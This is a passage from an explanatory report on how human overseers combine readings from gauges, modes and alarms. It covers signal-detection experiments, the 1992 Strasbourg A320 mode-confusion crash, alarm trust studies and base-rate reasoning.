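Eye position could also explain part of the result. The middle numbers in a line had the most influence, although Mabry had expected influence to increase from left to right. Participants had looked at a dot in the centre just before the display appeared, and 233 milliseconds leaves little time to look elsewhere. Mabry didn't record eye movements, so the experiments can't distinguish between a limit on combining the numbers and a limit on reading small digits away from the centre of gaze.

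### Peripheral and central noise

Random variation inside the observer, called internal noise, can also keep scores below the ideal. Peripheral noise enters as the person reads each indicator, for example when they misjudge the height of a bar. Central noise enters after they have combined the readings, for example when their cut-off drifts from one trial to the next. Mabry used a model by Robinson, Grantham and Berg in which the observer averages the readings:

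d′ = δ / √(σ²/*n* + *P*/*n* + *C*)

*P* is the variance of the peripheral noise and *C* is the variance of the central noise. Peripheral errors partly cancel out over many indicators, like the scatter in the indicators themselves, so *P*/*n* shrinks as *n* grows. Central noise does not shrink, because it affects the combined result only once. d′ can therefore never exceed δ/√*C*, however many indicators there are, which would explain why scores level off.

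The full model did not fit Mabry's data. The estimate of *P* was negative in every condition, which is impossible for a variance. It came out negative because scores for small displays rose faster than the square-root rule allows. Mabry therefore dropped *P* and fitted a single fixed variance in place of *C*, which worked reasonably well. At 233 milliseconds in the first experiment, this variance was 0.056 for gauges in a line and 0.594 for numbers in a square. With 16 elements, the formula then gives:

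- a d′ of about 2.5 for the gauges, or an efficiency of 47%
- a d′ of about 1.0 for the numbers, or an efficiency of 8%

The ideal d′ is 3.6. People who saw sixteen numbers in a square for less than a quarter of a second therefore did little better than if they had read just one number perfectly.

The fitted variance is a useful summary, but it doesn't show that central noise was the cause. Someone who reads two numbers perfectly and ignores the other 14 will also stop improving at two. The analysis of individual positions suggests that ignoring some of the numbers was a large part of the problem. Practice may also have hidden some of the effect of shorter exposures, because Mabry always tested longer ones first. The fitted variance for a line of gauges was even slightly lower at 233 milliseconds than at 500 in the first experiment.

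Other experiments have found similar limits. Legge, Gu and Luebker asked people to detect differences between two sets of data with up to 20 values, shown for 0.3 or 1 second. Efficiency was highest for scatterplots, at about 60% for differences in either the average or the spread, which corresponds to a d′ of about 77% of the ideal. Jones describes studies in which people judging a series of observations matched the square-root rule with up to five observations but fell short of it with seven. In another task, people judging the average size of objects benefited from having two or four objects but showed no significant further improvement with eight.

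### Indicators of unequal value

So far, every indicator has deserved the same weight. When they differ, the ideal observer multiplies each reading by a weight proportional to δ/σ², the difference between the two averages divided by the variance. If the variances are equal, the weights are proportional to the individual d′ values. For independent indicators with these weights, the ideal result is:

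d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

An observer who simply adds the readings gives them all the same weight. If their variances are equal, the result is:

d′ = (d′₁ + d′₂ + … + d′ₙ) / √*n*

The two formulas agree when every indicator has the same d′. Suppose instead that one good indicator has a d′ of 2 and two poor ones have a d′ of 0.5 each.

| Method | Calculation | d′ | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|
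| Best weights | √(4 + 0.25 + 0.25) | 2.12 | 86 |
| Good indicator only | 2 | 2.00 | 84 |
| Equal weights | (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / √3 | 1.73 | 81 |

Equal weighting does worse here than ignoring the two poor indicators, a possibility Jones also points out. The poor indicators contain some information, but at full weight they add more noise than evidence. With two indicators of equal variance, adding the weaker one at full weight helps only if its d′ is more than about 41% of the stronger one's.

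Equal weighting loses much less accuracy when the indicators are similar. If their d′ values are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the best weights give a d′ of 1.41 and equal weights give 1.39, a difference of less than half a percentage point in accuracy. Equal weighting is therefore a sensible shortcut when the indicators are roughly comparable, but a poor one when a few are much better than the rest.

People seem to use this shortcut even when it makes them less accurate. In *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, Elvers briefly showed people a line of 3, 6, 9 or 15 gauges and made some more diagnostic than others by increasing the difference between their two averages. With three gauges, people gave more weight to the more diagnostic ones, but the difference in weight was small compared with the best weighting. With six or more, they weighted all the gauges equally.

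In a second report, *Auditory Pattern Memory*, Sorkin (1988) stated that people emphasise the elements carrying the most information. In the 1989 report, written after Elvers had finished the analysis, Sorkin instead concluded that people find it very difficult to use the best weights when elements differ in value. Both statements can be true if people emphasise the better elements, but too little and only when there are few of them.

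Elvers's participants did better at recognising whole patterns. In another experiment, they looked for three patterns of gauge readings and sometimes had to say which one had appeared. Their scores matched predictions based on how well they detected each pattern alone, so watching for several patterns at once caused no errors beyond those predicted.

An indicator should also get less weight if its readings vary more. If two gauges have the same δ but one has twice the standard deviation, it should get a quarter of the weight, because the best weight is inversely proportional to the variance. Montgomery and Sorkin (1996), in *Observer Sensitivity to Element Reliability in a Multielement Visual Display*, tested this with nine graphical elements. People gave the reliable elements only slightly more weight than the unreliable ones. Their detection scores and weights were best when each element's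 brightness showed how reliable it was.

Brightness helped, which suggests that people performed below the best possible level partly because they did not know or remember which elements to trust. This fits earlier research summarised by Spahr, which found that people estimate averages accurately but tend to underestimate variability, both in sets of numbers and in spatial information such as hurricane tracks. Someone who underestimates how much an unreliable gauge varies will probably trust it too much.

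Jones cites experiments in which people did adjust how much weight they gave each of two cues, even when the cues' relative reliability changed randomly from trial to trial. These experiments concerned perception, where people may be able to see that a cue is unreliable, as with a blurred image. But a gauge needle or a number looks the same whether the sensor behind it is good or bad, unless the designer adds a signal of reliability, such as brightness.

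### How the experiments differ from real monitoring

An overseer usually has more than a quarter of a second to read a display. At Three Mile Island, the crew had time to look at each gauge repeatedly in the more than two hours before they shut the backup valve. The severe limits found at 117 or 233 milliseconds are more relevant to a quick glance at a group of gauges, during a routine scan or while the overseer is busy with something else. They should not be taken as limits on considered judgement, since people came close to the ideal with a one-second exposure in Sorkin and Weldon's study.

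In other ways the experiments were easier than real monitoring. Mabry's participants knew that about half the trials contained a signal and what the average value was for each source. They practised for weeks, had no other task and found out after every trial whether they had been right. All the elements used the same scale, and a high value always meant the same thing. A control-room operator must combine temperatures, pressures and flows in different units, may rarely see a serious fault and often gets no feedback on a judgement.

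Real operators also tend to read indicators one after another, so the order may matter. Sorkin's 1987 report describes an experiment in which the evidence came as a sequence of tones of different pitch. The last tone influenced people's answers most, the tones at the beginning less, and those in the middle least. An operator who checks a row of gauges in turn might likewise give too much weight to the last one, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because gauges stay in view and the operator can go back to them.

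### Learning what each indicator is worth

Overseers often have to learn from experience how informative an indicator is. In studies of multiple-cue probability learning, a person sees several cues, predicts a value and then finds out the true value. Over many trials, researchers can see whether the person has learned how the cues relate to the outcome.

A common way to analyse such judgements is the lens model, developed by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Mabry describes its three elements as the cues, the correct answer and the person's answer. Researchers fit one equation that predicts the correct answers from the cues and another that predicts the person's answers from the same cues. Comparing the two shows how the person's weights differ from the best ones. If whatever the equations leave unexplained is unrelated, the correlation between the person's answers and the correct ones is:

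accuracy = predictability × consistency × match

Predictability is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the correct answer. Consistency is how well a weighted sum predicts the person's own answers, and match is the correlation between the predictions of these two weighted sums. If these values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the person's accuracy is their product, 0.68, compared with 0.9 for the best weighted sum. Perfect consistency would raise the person's accuracy to 0.86, but a perfect match would raise it only to 0.72. In this example, the person loses more accuracy by applying their weights inconsistently from case to case than by having the wrong weights.

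Learning studies have mainly found that people learn simple linear relations between cues and outcomes quite well, but learn nonlinear ones more slowly and less completely. People in these studies usually have few cues and plenty of time, which may explain why they do better with linear relations than Elvers's results would suggest. They can also predict well with imperfect weights, since weighting cues equally reduces accuracy only slightly when the cues are similarly useful. When the relation is nonlinear, even the best possible weights can fail. For the pump light and flow reading, they give the right answer in only three of the four cases.

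## Why is it harder when one indicator changes the meaning of another?

When each indicator adds its own evidence, ignoring one does little harm. With four indicators that each have a d′ of 0.9, for example, it lowers the best possible score only from 82% to 78%. But when one indicator changes the meaning of another, ignoring it can make the rest useless, as with the pump light and the flow reading.

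Missing one indicator does just as much harm when there are more of them. Suppose the pump has a third indicator, a test light, and that a test reverses every entry in the table, so a combination that is normally healthy becomes a fault and vice versa. An overseer who reads two of the three indicators perfectly still has two possible cases left, one healthy and one a fault, and scores 50% if all eight combinations are equally likely. A fourth indicator of this kind would make 16 combinations and a fifth would make 32, but an overseer who missed only one indicator would still score 50% if all the combinations were equally likely.

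The overseer also can't keep a running total when the meaning of one reading depends on another. If each reading counted as separate evidence, the overseer could look at a gauge, become slightly more or less suspicious, and then forget the exact reading. But low flow by itself gives no reason to become more or less suspicious, so the overseer has to remember it until they have checked the pump light.

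### How many variables people can relate at once

Statisticians say that two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The pump table shows a two-way interaction, and adding the test light makes it three-way.

Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how far people can follow such interactions in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). They were given bar graphs of interacting variables and had to complete written descriptions to match them. The researchers chose interactions because people have to consider all the variables together and cannot easily split the problem into smaller ones.

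Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. With five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too, and one participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford's team concluded that four interacting variables are about the most a person can handle.

The number of variables may not be the only reason for the decline. If each variable has two values, a five-way interaction needs 32 bars, twice as many as a four-way one, so participants also had more to read and more chance of losing their place. However, the participants were academics with no other task to do at the same time, so the limit could well be lower for a busy overseer.

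The experiment grew out of a theory that Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) set out in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. They argue that the difficulty of a mental step depends on how many variables a person must relate at once, not simply on how many items the person must remember. In one of their examples, a person chooses a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, there are two related variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much money matters, there are three. If hunger also changes the effect of the other two, there are four.

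A short problem can therefore be hard. Halford and colleagues borrow a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. Everyone knows the days of the week, but the parts of the question mean little until the solver relates them to each other.

The two papers count variables differently. The 1998 theory includes the outcome, so its limit of four means three indicators plus the state they determine. The 2005 experiment counts only the variables that interact to produce the outcome, so its limit is four indicators. Halford and colleagues call the limit soft, so it is safer to conclude that difficulty rises steeply at around three or four interacting indicators than to treat either number as exact.

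### Grouping variables and working in steps

Halford and colleagues describe two ways people get around the limit to run systems with far more than four variables. One is to break a task into steps that each involve only a few variables. Counting a box of peas, for example, takes many steps, but none is demanding. The other is to group several variables into a single concept. An operator who thinks of temperature and pressure together as "margin to boiling" has one variable to relate to the rest of the plant instead of two.

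A person who groups variables can no longer see how those variables relate to each other. An operator who thinks only of the margin knows that it has shrunk, but not whether the water got hotter or the pressure fell.

Working in steps is especially useful for modes. The overseer first finds out which mode the system is in, then reads the other indicators by that mode's rules. Each step is simple. With the pump, the overseer first checks whether it is on, then whether the flow is what they would expect.

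However, the second step depends on the first still being right. An operator who checked the mode ten minutes ago and missed a change since then will misinterpret every reading that the change affects. Unlike random errors on separate gauges, these errors don't cancel out. Looking at more gauges may not help, because the operator is applying the same wrong rule to all of them.

### Learning the rule

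Experiments on category learning suggest that a rule takes extra effort to learn when one feature changes the meaning of another, even if only those two features matter. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) asked people to sort eight figures into two groups by trial and error. The figures varied in three features, each with two possible values, such as black or white. People learned fastest when a single feature determined the group. They made more errors when the rule had the same structure as the pump table, with, for example, black triangles and white squares in one group and black squares and white triangles in the other.

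Feldman (2000) later proposed that the difficulty of a rule depends on the length of its shortest logical description. The rule "the light is on" refers to one reading. The rule for a pump fault is "the light is on and the flow is low, or the light is off and the flow is normal", which refers to four readings.

### Missing a relation between visible values

Knowing the rule doesn't guarantee that someone will apply it. In *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) used relations that everybody already understands. They showed people a bar graph for 15 seconds and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Each graph contained something very unlikely that was visible only by comparing bars: a child who got shorter with age, a larger meal with fewer calories than a smaller one, or a phone battery that lasted longer under heavier use.

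Each participant saw one graph, with the two critical bars either close together or further apart. Afterwards they reported whether they had noticed the unlikely relation.

| Graph | Number of values | Missed it, bars apart | Missed it, bars together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone batteries | 4 | 58% | 32% |
| Restaurant meals | 4 | 54% | 24% |
| Children at three ages | 6 | 46% | 13% |
| Children at two ages | 4 | 44% | 0% |

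Boger and Franconeri recruited 30 people for each version of the first three graphs and 20 for each version of the last, an exploratory addition. They report that people were 1.8 to 3.4 times more likely to find the relation when the bars were together, but those figures are close to the ratios of the miss rates. In each of the first three comparisons, the share of people who noticed the relation was about 1.6 times as high when the bars were together.

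Most people can hold four values in mind, so the number of bars is unlikely to explain the misses. But four bars form six pairs, and Boger and Franconeri argue that people compare only one pair or so at a time and choose which to compare partly by position. An overseer searching for faults would probably check more pairs than these participants, who were not looking for errors. Even so, the results show that people can look at all the necessary values for 15 seconds and still miss what they mean together.

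### What pilots know about cockpit modes

Airline pilots must interpret conditional indicators on every flight. A modern autopilot has many modes, and the active ones determine what the aircraft does with the numbers the pilots have entered. The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main flight display, shows abbreviations for the active modes.

In one simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. The flight included events designed to reveal what the pilots understood about the automatic systems. Fewer than six had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven less common tasks.

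One of these was abandoning a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Above 64 knots, pilots can simply pull the throttle levers back. Below that speed, the automatic system pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it, so the same action has different results at different speeds. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot what they would do in this situation.

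| Response | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle and knew why | 3 |
| Disconnected it without understanding the reason | 1 |
| Knew how the system worked but left out this step | 3 |
| Did not understand how the system behaved during take-off | 13 |

Most of the errors came from gaps in the pilots' mental models. The three who knew how the system worked but left out the step didn't connect what they knew with the situation in front of them. The pilots gave spoken answers, and in a real emergency some might have held the levers back by force, as two of them suggested.

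Experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering new values for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the groups showed major differences on only three tasks. Ordinary flights seldom produce the unusual combinations of mode and event, so pilots can fly for years without discovering the gaps in their knowledge.

There can also be too many rules to learn from a manual. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes research by NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado on another airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The researchers found 289 rules for changes between its vertical modes, which control climbing and descending, and the training material covered fewer than half of them. They also found that modes with similar labels could make the aircraft behave very differently.

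### Looking at the mode display

A pilot who knows all the rules must still notice which mode is active. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that recorded pilots' eye movements. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. At three points, the experimenters changed the mode display to see whether the pilots would notice.

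The pilots looked at basic flight readings far more than at the indicators showing what the automatic systems were doing. They often didn't check modes they had selected or notice when the mode changed automatically. In other cases they looked at the mode display but didn't think about it enough to understand what the aircraft would do next.

An eye-tracking experiment by Björklund and colleagues (2006) likewise found that crews relied little on the mode display and used various other strategies to keep track of the autopilot. So a pilot who rarely looks at the display may still know the mode, for example from having just selected it. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can be aware of information they haven't looked at, and can also look at an indication without understanding it. Eye movements are therefore better evidence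 of how pilots monitor than of how often they get the mode wrong.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had been descending at about 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the normal rate for that approach. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) examines how one entry on the autopilot's control panel could have caused the rapid descent.

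The A320's pilots could set a descent in two ways. In flight path angle mode, they chose the angle of the path in degrees, and in vertical speed mode, they chose the rate of descent in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a separate button switched between them.

| Mode | Display | Meaning | Approximate rate of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | -3.3 | 3.3 degrees downwards | 800 feet a minute at approach speed |
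| Vertical speed | -33 | 3,300 feet a minute downwards | 3,300 feet a minute |

The pilots could not tell the modes apart by counting the knob's clicks. Each click changed the setting by 0.1 degrees in one mode and by 100 feet a minute in the other, so 33 clicks from zero gave the correct 3.3 degrees in the first and a disastrous 3,300 feet a minute in the second. Small letters in the window showed which mode was active, but the digits were three times as large. The pilots could also check the mode on the flight mode annunciator, but the main flight display did not show the selected angle or rate. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission of investigation concluded that pilots were likely to confuse 33 with 3.3 and that the mistake was then almost impossible to detect from the number alone.

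During the approach briefing, the captain correctly calculated that the descent required an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. The commission considered three explanations for the descent that followed.

| Explanation | The commission's assessment |
|---|---|
| The crew thought the autopilot was in flight path angle mode, having forgotten to change modes or pressed the wrong button | Quite probable |
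| The crew meant to use vertical speed mode, but entered the number from the briefing out of habit | Quite probable |
| The control panel malfunctioned, through a faulty mode button or a corrupted value | Not very probable |

Only the first of these is mode confusion in the strict sense. In that case, the crew would have had an outdated or mistaken idea of the mode and entered a number that was right for the mode they had in mind. In the second, they would have known the mode but not adjusted the number to it, a failure to combine two things they knew. It is impossible to tell from the recorded flight which happened, because both lead to the same entry in the same mode.

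A faulty mode button is also hard to rule out, since it too would have turned a correct entry of 3.3 into 33. A corrupted value is less likely because it would have had to produce, by chance, the same digits as the angle in the briefing. The commission also estimated that such faults occurred about once in a million flying hours, while mode errors that went unnoticed for some time occurred about once in 100,000. Both estimates are rough, and the second relies on incidents that crews chose to report.

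The commission wrote that it could not identify any scenario with certainty or show that the design of the controls had caused the accident. Later accounts can be more definite; FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, for example, calls the mistaken selection of vertical speed "highly probable".

All three explanations leave open why the crew didn't notice the steep descent, which lasted just under a minute before the crash. The vertical speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. With 18 seconds left, the aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum height for its distance from the airport's radio beacon. To see this, the pilots had to compare the altimeter with the distance reading and the approach chart, and there is no sign that they did.

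The captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast. With 28 seconds left, he extended the airbrakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, but he didn't ask why the speed was rising. The commission interpreted this as almost complete confidence that the autopilot was doing what he had asked. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, which had become difficult after a late change of plan. They were also new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on it. Air Inter's A320s lacked the system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA also points to poor communication between the two men.

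### Repeating the error in a simulator

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes two earlier approaches in which A320 crews made the suspected mistake. At Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, the crews wanted a three-degree descent but had the autopilot in vertical speed mode. Both crews recovered, but only after descending well below the intended path.

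Johnson and Pritchett then staged the error with 12 airline pilots in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each pilot supervised a series of approaches in poor visibility and told an experimenter, who acted as the second pilot, which settings to enter. The first three approaches were normal. On the fourth, the pilot asked for a flight path angle as before, but the experimenter engaged vertical speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet a minute instead of at an angle of 3.2 degrees.

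| Pilot's response | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Noticed at once and asked for the mode to be corrected | 1 |
| Took control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took control after losing about 2,800 feet, some 500 feet above the ground | 6 |
| Took no action before hitting the ground | 4 |

(The paper's summary lists seven pilots in the third group, but that would make 13 in all.) An aircraft 500 feet up and descending at 3,200 feet a minute is less than ten seconds from the ground. Johnson and Pritchett count only the first two pilots as having acted in time.

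All 12 pilots noticed that something was wrong. The increasing speed and rate of descent worried and confused them, but only one worked out that the mode was the cause. Some asked for airbrakes, as the Strasbourg captain had used, or for a shallower angle, without realising that the autopilot was not following an angle. They treated the abnormal readings one by one, although the mode explained all of them.

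The experiment made the error harder to catch in several ways. None of the pilots had flown an A320, and they had only a few approaches in which to learn the displays. Because someone else entered the settings, they had less reason to suspect a mistake. The researchers told them that the study was about when they would see the runway, to keep their attention on a transparent display in front of the window. That display did not show the mode, and the Strasbourg captain had a similar one. These conditions make the results relevant to that crash, but experienced A320 crews who chose their own settings would probably fail less often.

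### Changing the display

After the crash, Airbus changed the display window so that a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appears as "-3300", while an angle of 3.3 degrees still appears as "-3.3". A pilot who reads the number correctly no longer has to remember or look up the mode to know what it means.

The new format should help with both explanations that the commission considered quite probable. A pilot who thinks he is setting an angle, or who enters the briefed number out of habit, would see four digits and no decimal point. The format would not help a pilot who never looks at the window, or reveal a corrupted value if the window still showed the correct one. Johnson and Pritchett used the original two-digit format for all their pilots, so their experiment shows how easily the error can go unnoticed but not how many pilots the new format would have alerted.

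The commission also found weaknesses in the displays that pilots use to check their entries. The main flight display didn't show the selected vertical value, and the commission suggested that an excessive rate of descent might need to be shown in red, which means pilots must act immediately, instead of amber. These changes would give the crew another chance to catch the error after making it, while different number formats make the error less likely.

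Better training could address the gaps in pilots' mental models. Mumaw argues that courses concentrate on how to operate the automatic systems and should also explain why each mode exists and when to use it. Boeing was preparing material on this in 2000 but had not yet tested whether it improved performance.

Researchers tested a redesigned flight mode annunciator in a simulator with 12 qualified pilots and eight aerospace engineers. The participants looked at the new version for shorter periods and reported a lower workload. They may have looked for less time because the modes were easier to read, or because they thought less about what they saw. A more direct test would be to engage the wrong mode, as Johnson and Pritchett did, and compare how many pilots notice it with each display.

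## How do people judge several alarms at once?

An alarm turns a reading into a yes-or-no signal by comparing it with a limit. The operator then doesn't have to watch a gauge, but alarms sometimes sound when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. The operator must decide how much to trust each alarm and how much a second alarm should change that judgement.

### Base rates and the chance that an alarm is true

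How much to trust an alarm depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases that have a fault. Suppose faults occur in 1% of cases, and alarm A catches 90% of them but also sounds in 10% of healthy cases. In 10,000 cases, it sounds for 90 of the 100 faults and for 990 of the 9,900 healthy cases. Because healthy cases are so common, only 90 of the 1,080 times it sounds, or about 8%, are true alarms.

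Now add alarm B, which has the same error rates and makes its errors independently of A. The same 10,000 cases divide as follows.

| Alarms sounding | Faults | Healthy cases | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| A only | 9 | 891 | 1% |
| B only | 9 | 891 | 1% |
| Neither | 1 | 8,019 | 0.01% |

When both alarms sound, the chance of a fault rises from 8% to 45%, still slightly less than even. When A sounds and B stays silent, the chance is 1%, the same as if the overseer had no alarms. Each alarm is nine times as likely to sound in a faulty case as in a healthy one, so an alarm that sounds multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. Each is also nine times as likely to stay silent in a healthy case, so an alarm that stays silent divides the odds by nine, and the two effects cancel out. They would not cancel exactly if the alarms had different error rates, but silence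 from a working alarm is always evidence that the system is healthy.

The 45% figure depends on the two alarms' errors being independent. When there is no fault, a false alarm from A must not make one from B more likely, and when there is a fault, the same must be true of misses. If both alarms apply the same limit to the same sensor, they always sound together, so the second adds no information and the chance of a fault stays at 8%.

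Many pairs of alarms fall between these extremes. Suppose A and B still both sound for 81 of the 100 faults, but B also sounds in half of the healthy cases in which A does, perhaps because they share some wiring. Both alarms then sound in 495 healthy cases instead of 99, and the chance of a fault when both sound is 81 in 576, or 14%. An overseer who assumed the alarms were independent would think a fault about three times as likely as it was. The overseer can't tell from the panel whether two lit alarms share a sensor, and so has to know how the system is wired.

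### Obeying, ignoring or checking an alarm

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 people, on how people respond to alarms that are often wrong. In a simulated chemical plant, participants did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. After each inspection, participants could let the container pass or send it back for rework.

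At every level of reliability, the alarm sounded for 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of bad containers from about 5% to about 82%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were correct. Each participant worked with one of these five levels, practised with feedback, and then saw a table of the alarm's actual hits and errors. Right and wrong answers counted equally, and so did the two kinds of error.

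In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check the alarm, so their best policy was to obey every alarm if more than half were true and ignore every one if fewer than half were. Nearly everyone obeyed when 70% or 90% of alarms were true. At the three lower rates of true alarms, 16 of the 35 participants ignored at least nine alarms in ten, three obeyed almost all of them, and the other 16 obeyed some and ignored others.

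Obeying some alarms and ignoring others lowers accuracy when nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Where 30% of alarms were true, the five people who mixed their responses obeyed 47% of alarms on average. If they chose at random, they would be right about 51% of the time (0.47 × 0.30 + 0.53 × 0.70), compared with 70% if they ignored every alarm. But ignoring every alarm is better only if missing a true alarm and obeying a false one are equally serious, which is rarely the case in a power plant or a cockpit.

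In the second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm by opening an image of the container that always showed its true condition, but checking took about eight seconds and kept them from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm after many false ones, almost disappeared. Participants checked nearly all the alarms even when nine in ten were false.

| Share of alarms that were true | Best possible score without checking | Participants' score with checking available |
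|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

People made fewer errors with the alarms that were usually false, because they checked them. With the most trustworthy alarm, they scored slightly below the 90% they would have got by obeying it every time. Checking an alarm always led to the right answer, so participants must have left some alarms unanswered.

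Manzey and colleagues point out that obeying an alarm that is true 90% of the time carries the same 10% risk of error as ignoring one that is true 10% of the time. Participants often accepted the first risk but almost never the second, although the payments treated both errors alike. Their caution slowed them down, and at the three lower levels they completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

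When the chance that an alarm's silence was correct fell from 98% to 93%, participants went from checking almost no silent cases to checking about 40% of them. A few misses therefore reduced their trust in silence more than many false alarms reduced their attention to alarms.

Making the check take 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly, while adding a third task reduced it more. With the third task, participants ignored most of the alarms that were true 10% of the time and obeyed, without checking, most of those that were true 70% of the time. People check doubtful alarms when they have time, so the benefit of checking may be smallest in an emergency.

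These experiments show how people combine an alarm with a source that is never wrong. In a control room, the second source is often another fallible alarm, and the operator must decide how much to trust each. The gauge experiments described earlier suggest that people do this poorly unless the display shows how the sources differ in reliability.

### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm marks that difference by having more than two levels, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault". In the two-alarm example, a machine that combined A and B could signal "probable" when both sound and "possible" when only one does. In 10,000 cases, it would signal 180 probable faults, of which 81 were real, and 1,800 possible ones, of which 18 were real. With time for only 180 checks, the overseer could find 81 faults by checking the probable cases. If the machine gave the same signal whenever either alarm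 sounded, 180 checks chosen at random from the 1,980 alarms would find about nine.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people keep up a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a screen came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" source. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such a system can improve performance on both tasks, that people combine its information with their own reading of the numbers, and that using it does not necessarily demand more attention.

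Later results on graded alarms are mixed. Manzey and colleagues report that in Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, graded alarms significantly improved decisions compared with two-level alarms when people had no other information. But Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey also studied people who could check the underlying data, and in one comparison found no benefit over two-level alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, also found no benefit over two-level alarms when student pilots used three-level collision warnings while doing a task similar to flying.

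This pattern may arise partly because people can check the alarms. If they can look at the data and find out for certain whether an alarm is true, knowing beforehand how likely it was adds little accuracy. The grading could still save time by showing which alarms to check, but only if people are willing to leave the less likely ones unchecked. Manzey's participants were willing to do that only when they were very busy.

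### Counts instead of probabilities

People might adjust better for base rates if they received the numbers in a clearer form. Most of the evidence comes from medical problems, in which a test result corresponds to an alarm. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) gave 64 medical students four such problems to solve without a calculator. In one, a woman has a positive mammogram and a positive ultrasound, and the student must work out her chance of having breast cancer.

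Students saw the information either as probabilities or as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group of people.

| Information | As probabilities | As counts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% of women have breast cancer | 100 of 10,000 women have it |
| Mammogram, women with cancer | 80% test positive | 80 of 100 test positive |
| Mammogram, women without cancer | 9.6% test positive | 950 of 9,900 test positive |
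| Ultrasound, women with cancer | 95% test positive | 76 of those 80 also test positive |
| Ultrasound, women without cancer | 4% test positive | 38 of those 950 also test positive |

With the counts, finding the answer takes one addition and one division. Of the 76 + 38 = 114 women with two positive tests, 76, or 67%, have cancer. Only 6% of students found the answer from the probabilities, while 38% found it from the counts. Across all four problems, the averages were 7% with probabilities and 45% with counts. A problem with three tests was no harder than the one with two.

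Besides simplifying the arithmetic, the counts show how many women test positive on both tests, so the reader doesn't need to know whether the tests' errors are independent. The probability version leaves this out, so a student has to assume independence to get the expected answer. If the two tests tended to be wrong about the same women, the counts could show that with a number larger than 38 in the last row.

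A short lesson helped more. Hoffrage and colleagues gave another 78 students two pages of instruction on a problem with one test, then gave them the problem with two tests. Of the students who learned to put probabilities into a formula, 22% solved it, compared with 40% of those who learned to turn probabilities into counts and 81% of those who learned with counts and also received counts in the new problem.

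Tree diagrams can also help if they show counts. In *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2018) gave 388 medical students problems involving two tests. Trees with counts improved the students' performance, especially when the relevant branches stood out, but trees with probabilities did not.

These tests required a nearly exact number, which is more precision than an overseer needs. Someone who answers 60% instead of 67% fails the test but would probably make the same decision. But the students had plenty of time. In the 2021 study *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, which used simpler problems, 60% of participants succeeded with a tree of counts, the best format, and they typically needed about three minutes. Counts are therefore better suited to training, or to a note prepared in advance such as "these two alarms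 sounded together 180 times and 81 were real", than to calculation during an emergency.

### The alarm flood at Toledo, 2022

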